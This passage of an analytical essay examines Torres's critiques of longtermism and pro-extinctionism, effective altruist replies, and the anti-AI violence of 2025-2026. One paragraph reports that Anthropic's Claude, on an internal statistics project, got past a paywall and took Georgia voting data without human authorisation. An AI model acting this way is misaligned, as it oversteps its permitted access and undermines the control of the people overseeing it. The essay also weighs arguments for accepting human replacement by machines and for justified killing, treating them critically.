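Yudkowsky's statement is conditional. In a podcast interview that the Truthdig article quotes, he says that if sacrificing humanity were the only way to reliably produce superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun, he "would ultimately make that trade-off". He adds that people do not face this choice now, and he opposes building such machines in the near future. The remark is good evidence of what he values, but it gives little reason to think he is trying to bring about humanity's replacement.

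Elon Musk has moved from predicting that humanity would give rise to digital superintelligence towards approving of it. He had said that humanity increasingly looked like a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, a bootloader being the small program that starts up a computer. In an earlier interview he had given biological intelligence a continuing role as a backstop. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people, though the post doesn't say what should happen to people afterwards. Musk had also fired Michael Druggan, an employee of his company xAI, for a much plainer statement. According to Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare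 and Utilitarian Ethics*, Druggan wrote that if a superintelligence harvested the atoms in human bodies to build data centres, people should "accept that fate".

The cases of Peter Thiel and Sam Altman are much weaker. A New York Times columnist asked Thiel, an investor, whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and he hesitated for a long time. When the columnist asked again whether it should survive, Thiel said "Yes". He then said he wanted technology to transform people, but would rather keep his body than become a computer program. Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed up to have his brain preserved so that someone could later digitise it, which shows he wants to live for a very long time.

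Torres concludes from such cases that pro-extinctionism is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier similarly says that many AI researchers he talks to believe it would be good to "wipe out people". Lanier's account and Faggella's guest list show that the idea has a following among people who build AI, but not how large that following is.

To reach a majority, Torres has to include people who are indifferent to human extinction, an attitude Torres calls "extinction neutralism". The example is the longtermist Toby Ord, who expects people to become something beyond present humanity but never says that the species should die out. Torres argues in the Truthdig article that neutralism is "essentially indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice", because posthumans would have good reason to get rid of people who used up resources. Ord could accept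 this forecast of posthuman behavior and campaign for protections, or he could reject it.

The term "AI successionism" has recently become popular for the view that machines are humanity's rightful heirs. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that it leaves out many pro-extinctionists who want posthumans to be transformed versions of people and expect to survive the change themselves. Torres replies to those who hope to upload their minds that a copy is not the person copied. If it were, two copies of one mind, one in France and one in China, would be a single person in both places at once. If Torres is right, the uploaders would be killing themselves by mistake, which counts as error in Torres's 2016 terms. The argument doesn't apply to someone who, like Thiel, wants to keep a living body.

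### Torres's own view of extinction

Torres does not think that human extinction would be bad in every case. The 2025 paper by Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and compares three positions. They can be written as one sum. Let H be the suffering and premature death involved in dying out, and L any further loss from there being no people afterwards. The badness of extinction is then

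H + L

Equivalence theorists hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. Further-loss theorists hold that the absence of future people is an additional loss, and for a longtermist who counts 10^58 future people, it dwarfs the harm done in the process of going extinct. Pro-extinctionists hold that a world without people would be an improvement. Most of them still regard the harm of going extinct as a great evil, and many forbid causing extinction by violence. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children.

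Torres is an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications". On this view, extinction would not be bad if everyone freely chose to remain childless and nobody suffered as the population dwindled. But a superintelligence killing more than 8 billion people would be the worst catastrophe possible, and Torres supports measures to prevent such catastrophes because of the suffering and death they would cause. Torres adds that the harm may be greater than the number of deaths indicates, since people who knew they were the last would lose the comfort of knowing that life goes on after a disaster.

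In a footnote, Torres denies being a pro-extinctionist but expresses some sympathy with three arguments for the view: that existence is inherently bad, that the actual world contains too much misery, and that humans are destroying the biosphere. Torres is also sympathetic to some further-loss views.

This position fits Torres's warnings about violence well. If L is zero, the attack on Germany kills far more people than it can be expected to save, regardless of how many unborn people are at stake.

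The equivalence view fits the warnings about replacement less well. If people gradually and freely chose to have artificial children, as Shiller proposes, and nobody suffered or died early, a strict equivalence theorist would have no objection. Torres can still object that real replacement would involve coercion or killing, and much of the case against Silicon Valley depends on that prediction. But the Truthdig article also appeals to readers who "value our species" and think it should survive, which is a reason to count its disappearance as a loss. The qualifications in the academic paper allow for that loss. They also narrow the disagreement with longtermists, since both sides would then accept that something is lost when humanity ends, and would disagree about what it is and how much it matters.

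Torres is also more generous to some pro-extinctionists than to others. Torres credits Benatar and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement with rejecting violence, even though their theories favour an empty world. But Torres treats Ord's silence about the fate of *Homo sapiens* as little better than approval. Torres's reason is that Silicon Valley has power and the antinatalists do not. Power makes a person's harmful views more dangerous, but it is not evidence that the person holds such views.

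In 2016, Torres counted the loss of a posthuman future as part of what made a catastrophe existential. Torres now opposes a posthuman takeover, a position that would look like an ideology of stagnation by the 2016 standard. The rationalist writer Scott Alexander still argues in roughly the 2016 terms. Torres quotes him as saying that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would leave people in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

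The April 2025 article urged people to stop the replacement of humanity as urgently as they would stop a killer asteroid. A reader who relied on that sentence alone might feel entitled to use force, but in October 2026 Torres wrote that they did not advocate any response "beyond debate and persuasion".

### What has stayed the same

Torres's 2016 argument that a catastrophe needs both an agent and a tool still applies, and it poses a problem for the later work. In 2016, Torres agreed with experts who called superintelligence the greatest long-term threat to human survival. In the 2025 paper, Torres is "quite skeptical" of the arguments that it would kill everyone. Yet the April 2025 article ranks the ideology behind superintelligence as an existential threat "no less serious than thermonuclear war". People who want machines to replace humanity can't succeed unless someone can build machines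 capable of it. To support the ranking, Torres needs either more confidence that such machines can be built or an explanation of how the attempt alone could do comparable damage.

Torres also still worries about individuals. In 2016, Torres expected lone wolves, whose limited means had kept them from doing much harm, to become more dangerous as technology grew more powerful and accessible. *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* (Torres 2026) describes what may be an early case. In October 2026, hackers who may have used AI agents switched supermarket refrigerators across France to their defrost setting, ruining millions of dollars' worth of food. Torres calls the wider series of attacks "potentially catastrophic". Such attackers need not be suicidal or omnicidal, or have any view about the long-term future.

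The same article reports a case with no human attacker, in which Anthropic's model Claude, working on an internal statistics project, got past a paywall and took voting data from the state of Georgia without human authorisation. The harm was slight because the data were aggregate counts that the state sells to the public. In 2016 Torres had treated existing AI systems as tools and reserved the word "agent" for machines of at least human-level intelligence that chose their own actions. A model that breaks a rule without being told to is harder to classify as either.

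## How effective altruists reply, and where the two sides part

### Longtermism without Bostrom's assumptions

Haydn Belfield, who works on existential risk, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum to Torres's 2021 book. He accepts many of the book's criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they don't apply to newer versions of longtermism, especially the one in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

Ord doesn't rely on total utilitarianism to argue for protecting the future. He also finds support in conservatism, virtue ethics and obligations to the past. The argument doesn't require digital people or space colonies either, because, as Belfield points out, trillions of people would still be born if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted only as long as an average mammalian species.

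A longtermist need not want posthumans either. Ord proposes a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what to do with its potential before enhancing people or settling much of space. Belfield says longtermists would not necessarily count it as a catastrophe if humanity then chose to stay as it is. This partly answers Torres's example of a thriving world in which technology stops improving. But nobody in that world chooses to stop, so a follower of Ord might still object to it. In a 2020 forum discussion of the example, one member agreed with Torres that the plateau was no catastrophe, but thought that permanently losing the ability to settle space would be one because it would make extinction inevitable.

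Belfield also thinks the tiny probabilities in Torres's examples are out of date. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield suggests that good policies, such as strong arms control, could reduce the risk by 1 to 10 per cent. One per cent of one-sixth is about 0.17 percentage points. If the catastrophe is extinction, that reduction saves about 13 million lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. That is enough to justify spending money on it without counting Bostrom's 10^58 future people.

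But higher probabilities also make violence easier to justify. In Häggström's example, bombing Germany is justified only if future people count. If the plotter's chance of success were one in a hundred, killing 80 million Germans would save 80 million living people in expectation, so the attack would break even without counting future people. Belfield's reply makes longtermism less dependent on speculative numbers, but it doesn't give a longtermist any reason to reject such an attack.

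### What would hold a believer back

Belfield treats the charge that longtermism justifies mass murder as a classic objection to consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Philosophers have standard answers to this objection, such as disputing the imagined case or showing that rival theories require similar acts. He also finds the charge odd when made against people who give such priority to peace and disarmament.

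A commenter in the 2020 discussion made the same point with real cases, including torture, civilian deaths in war and the atomic bombings of Japan, all of which people defended without mentioning the far future. But the commenter noted that these cases trade actual lives for other actual lives, whereas under Bostrom's reasoning the trade can be for extra lives that would otherwise never begin. People were already willing to trade lives, then, but longtermism can greatly increase the number on one side of the trade. The commenter suggested that effective altruists shouldn't promote this kind of consequentialism in public without important caveats, and should correct naive calculations. Another participant thought Torres's concerns about utopianism were well placed and deserved more discussion.

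In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit accepts that utopian ideologies have led to some of the worst atrocities in recent history, and calls it an open question whether longtermism is more prone to this than other ideologies. She first argues that longtermists are unlikely to take harm lightly, since they tend to donate, worry about nuclear war and often avoid meat. She recognises that this doesn't guarantee how future longtermists will behave, and adds that the movement's own writers have warned against taking expected value too seriously, while several of its organisations publish advice against doing harm for good ends. She also says that most longtermists have no detailed utopia in mind and agree more about what to avoid than about what to build.

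Her other safeguard is moral uncertainty, the subject of a book Ord co-wrote with William MacAskill. Someone who is unsure whether utilitarianism is true should hesitate before an act that most other moral views condemn. How much this restrains them depends on how they combine the views. If they give more weight to theories on which more is at stake, the theory with the highest stakes can determine their choice even when they think it is probably false. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly warns that some ways of comparing value across moral theories seem to lead to "fanatical conclusions".

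None of these safeguards is a side constraint. Balwit says that she isn't a utilitarian and that some longtermists are deontologists, who think certain acts are wrong whatever their results. So a longtermist can accept a firm rule against killing, but the rule has to come from outside longtermism as Balwit defines it.

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, comes closer to explaining why a believer should adopt such a rule. In Asterisk, Brennan describes "getting off the crazy train", the rationalist and effective altruist term for refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan's reason is that human reasoning is fallible, so a person who thinks a genocide is justified is far more likely to be wrong than right. If genocide really were justified in one situation in a billion, and a clever person wrongly thought so in one in ten thousand, only about one in 100,000 such conclusions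 would be correct. These numbers are invented, but such conclusions will usually be wrong whenever mistakes are much more common than real exceptions.

That is a good argument for a rule, but it won't stop someone who keeps multiplying probabilities by payoffs. One chance in 100,000 of saving 10^14 lives is still worth a billion lives in expectation. Brennan admits that nobody has found a principled point at which to stop following this reasoning. Brennan also sees why this matters more for effective altruists, since they act on some of their theories, while most philosophers largely ignore their own outside the classroom.

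People who sincerely accept a rule against killing may still break it if extinction seems near. Häggström's rule is absolute, but many people would allow an exception when enough lives are at stake, and 8 billion is more than most of them would require. Someone who believes that everyone is about to die, and that violence would prevent it, could therefore abandon the rule without thinking about future generations.

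### The quarrel over TESCREAL

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, criticised the TESCREAL label from the left in 2023. They agreed that futurist philosophies have flaws, but thought that treating them as a toxic bundle promoted by Silicon Valley elites was a style of conspiracy theory. They called the label "an excuse for lazy scholarship and bad arguments". They discussed its problems again in July 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times?* One effective altruist defended Torres's use of the label, saying that apart from cosmism the overlaps were obvious and that all the labels would fit Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Some people hold most of these beliefs, but that doesn't show that a typical member of any one group does.

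Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders see assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat shared assumptions as shared beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths.

In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres answers, "Family disputes can be vicious," but says the parties "share most everything else". On this view, effective altruists disagree about timing with accelerationists, who want rapid and unregulated AI development, but both ultimately want to spread a civilisation through space. When the philosopher Seth Lazar called the concept "highly polemical" and complained that it ignores other strands in the history of AI, Torres replied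 that polemic is in the eye of the beholder, and that the concept is new and its use is growing.

Torres's answer may be right about the goal, but who might turn violent also depends heavily on timing. A person who thinks the next AI system could kill everyone has a motive to attack the company building it. Andreessen has no such motive, even if he and Yudkowsky agree about colonizing space.

### Giving up maxipok

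In January 2026 MacAskill himself came out against Bostrom's rule. He and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that people who care about the long term should also try to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become permanent this century. In one of their examples, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent less valuable for good. If V is the value of the future without such a government, then the expected value is

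0.99V without the world government, and 0.95V with it.

Maxipok favours the government, the worse option, because it is based only on the risk of catastrophe. The threat in this example is the one Torres studied in 2016, and MacAskill and Assadi give longtermists a reason to refuse a drastic remedy for it. But the same reasoning would favour the government if it reduced the future's value by only half a per cent.

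Rejecting maxipok therefore weakens Torres's claim that longtermists must put preventing existential catastrophe above everything else, but the stakes remain huge. MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to work on "grand challenges", where decisions change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. With 10^14 future lives, a thousandth is 100 billion, about twelve times the number of people now alive. Anyone prepared to kill for the far future would now have more occasions to consider it, since the choice of a constitution could matter as much as a pandemic. MacAskill and Assadi do not recommend killing, and they propose measures such as treaties that expire unless governments renew them. However, their paper compares outcomes without comparing the means of reaching them.

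They also examine a theory that would rule out the attack on Germany, on which the total value of the future has an upper limit. On this theory, for any given sacrifice, some chances are too small to justify it. But they find serious problems with the theory. If the limit on goodness is low and there is no limit on badness, even a minuscule chance of a universe full of suffering outweighs all the good that people could achieve, and one of the best things to do "might be to promote human extinction". They don't endorse this conclusion, but raise it to show that such a theory can't support maxipok. It is close to the conclusion that worried Torres in 2016, when the danger seemed to come from negative utilitarians.

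### Is longtermism fanatical?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a study published on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their factual and moral beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means, including brutal violence. It distinguishes this from what philosophers call fanaticism, which is letting tiny chances of enormous value determine one's choices.

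They judge that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping rebellion and the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are the Congo under Leopold II, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War. They count only intentional mass killing, which excludes accidental famines and pandemics. The ten atrocities killed 181 million people, or 68 per cent of the deaths in all 116 events that killed more than 100,000 people.

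The authors admit that many of their classifications are debatable and that fanaticism was never the only cause. They also started with atrocities and then examined the killers, so their figures can't show how often fanatics become killers. By their own rough estimate, 500 million to 1 billion people alive today are ideological fanatics, and very few of them will take part in a massacre.

Longtermism, as its philosophers present it, doesn't fit the first trait. Belfield, Balwit and MacAskill all stress uncertainty, and a long reflection makes no sense for people who already know the answer. Some individuals are much more certain. Yudkowsky, for example, is confident that superintelligence would kill everyone.

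The second trait also fits badly, because longtermists count everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. People who regarded one another as irredeemably evil would probably not go to the same parties.

Only the third trait is hard to judge. A longtermist with a side constraint doesn't have it, but one who maximises without limit could be willing to do anything the calculation favoured. The study describes fanatics much as Torres describes utopians, as people for whom a promised paradise justifies any method. It also suggests that fanatics may think further ahead than democratic politicians, so long-term thinking is not a protection in itself.

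Longtermism therefore doesn't count as fanaticism by the study's test, but this doesn't fully answer Torres. The authors hold that people have no motivation for mass harm unless they hate an enemy, but Häggström's president bombs Germans because of a calculation, without hating them. By the study's count, actors who were not fanatical caused 40 million deaths, or 16 per cent of those from mass violence since 1800. The authors, who themselves reason as longtermists, seem aware of the danger. They warn against trying to disempower fanatics "at all cost", since such absolutism could itself lead to conflict.

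### Violence in 2025 and 2026

Brennan complained in Asterisk that Torres had not shown that TESCREALists were doing anything extreme. Since then there have been several cases of violence or threats to test the prediction against.

The deadliest cases involve the Zizians, a small group that emerged from the fringes of the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community. In *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, Ramer (2026) links the group to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an attack on a California landlord, who was later killed. A couple died in Pennsylvania. A border agent and another member died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025. In June 2026 prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering the Pennsylvania couple, who were her parents. She denies any involvement. In *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*, Barmann (2026)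 reports that the district attorney conceded there was still no "smoking gun". Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities call the group's leader, still faced a federal gun case in Maryland in November (Fenton 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

Ramer describes the Zizians as sharing radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. But the dead are a landlord, two parents, a border agent and two of the group's own members. Killing them would do nothing to stop AI or secure the far future, and no court has established why most of them died. The group shows that violent groups can form near the rationalist community, but it is poor evidence that longtermist reasoning leads to killing.

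The attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a better test. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of his house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside. Religion News Service reports 13 felony charges, including attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, 2026), and in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

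The evidence of motive in the Sam Altman attack is unusually direct. According to *Fighting technology is futile* (Dee, 2026), the suspect was reportedly carrying a document that listed AI executives and investors with their home addresses and included a section about "our impending extinction". In January he had told a podcast that he was an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes online messages in which he called AI development "a race to the grave" and wrote that it was "time to actually act". His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, which may explain the attack as much as his beliefs do.

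If the allegations are true, fear of extinction is the most likely ideological motive. The reported passages are about people dying and losing their dominance on Earth, not about trillions of descendants in space. In Torres's 2016 test, such an attacker would not press the doomsday button, and would be trying to kill the people he thought were about to press it. The attack is also much smaller in scale than the "genocidal catastrophe" Torres warned of in 2021.

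Sam Kirchner, who co-founded the protest group Stop AI, may have abandoned a rule against violence. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on reporting in The Atlantic, recounts that he allegedly assaulted another leader of the group after declaring that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". He disappeared in November 2025. Callers told police he had threatened to buy powerful weapons and kill OpenAI employees, and the company locked down its offices. These are allegations and second-hand warnings, and the article does not report that he attacked the company.

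Other incidents have little to do with extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Ellis and colleagues report that a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic allegedly threatened its employees' children over a supposed theft. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, sees the Altman attack as part of a quiet escalation of anti-technology violence over several years. That account explains the Indianapolis shooting better than longtermism does, and it is also consistent with Moreno-Gama's case.

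Yudkowsky responded to the attack by insisting that "only law can prevent extinction". Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that Stop AI and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, both condemned the violence and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had posted on Pause AI's online server.

*You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post by an AI safety advocate, responds to the taunt that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would be bombing AI companies. It argues, among other things, that terrorism would backfire by discrediting the movement. This is probably true, and it gives even a pure maximiser a reason for restraint. But someone who came to believe that one attack would work could set that prediction aside.

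Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" for their followers' violence. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* makes a gentler version of the argument. The LessWrong author calls it a double standard to blame people who warn of a real danger for what others do about it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says groups like Pause AI reflect genuine public concern and do not necessarily lead to radicalisation.

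If frightening predictions are to blame, Torres has made them too. In the Religion News Service article, which opens with the attack on Altman's home, Torres says that in even the best outcome of the race to build AGI, "our species is sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". A reader could find that as alarming as anything Yudkowsky has written, and could want to stop the race without being a longtermist.
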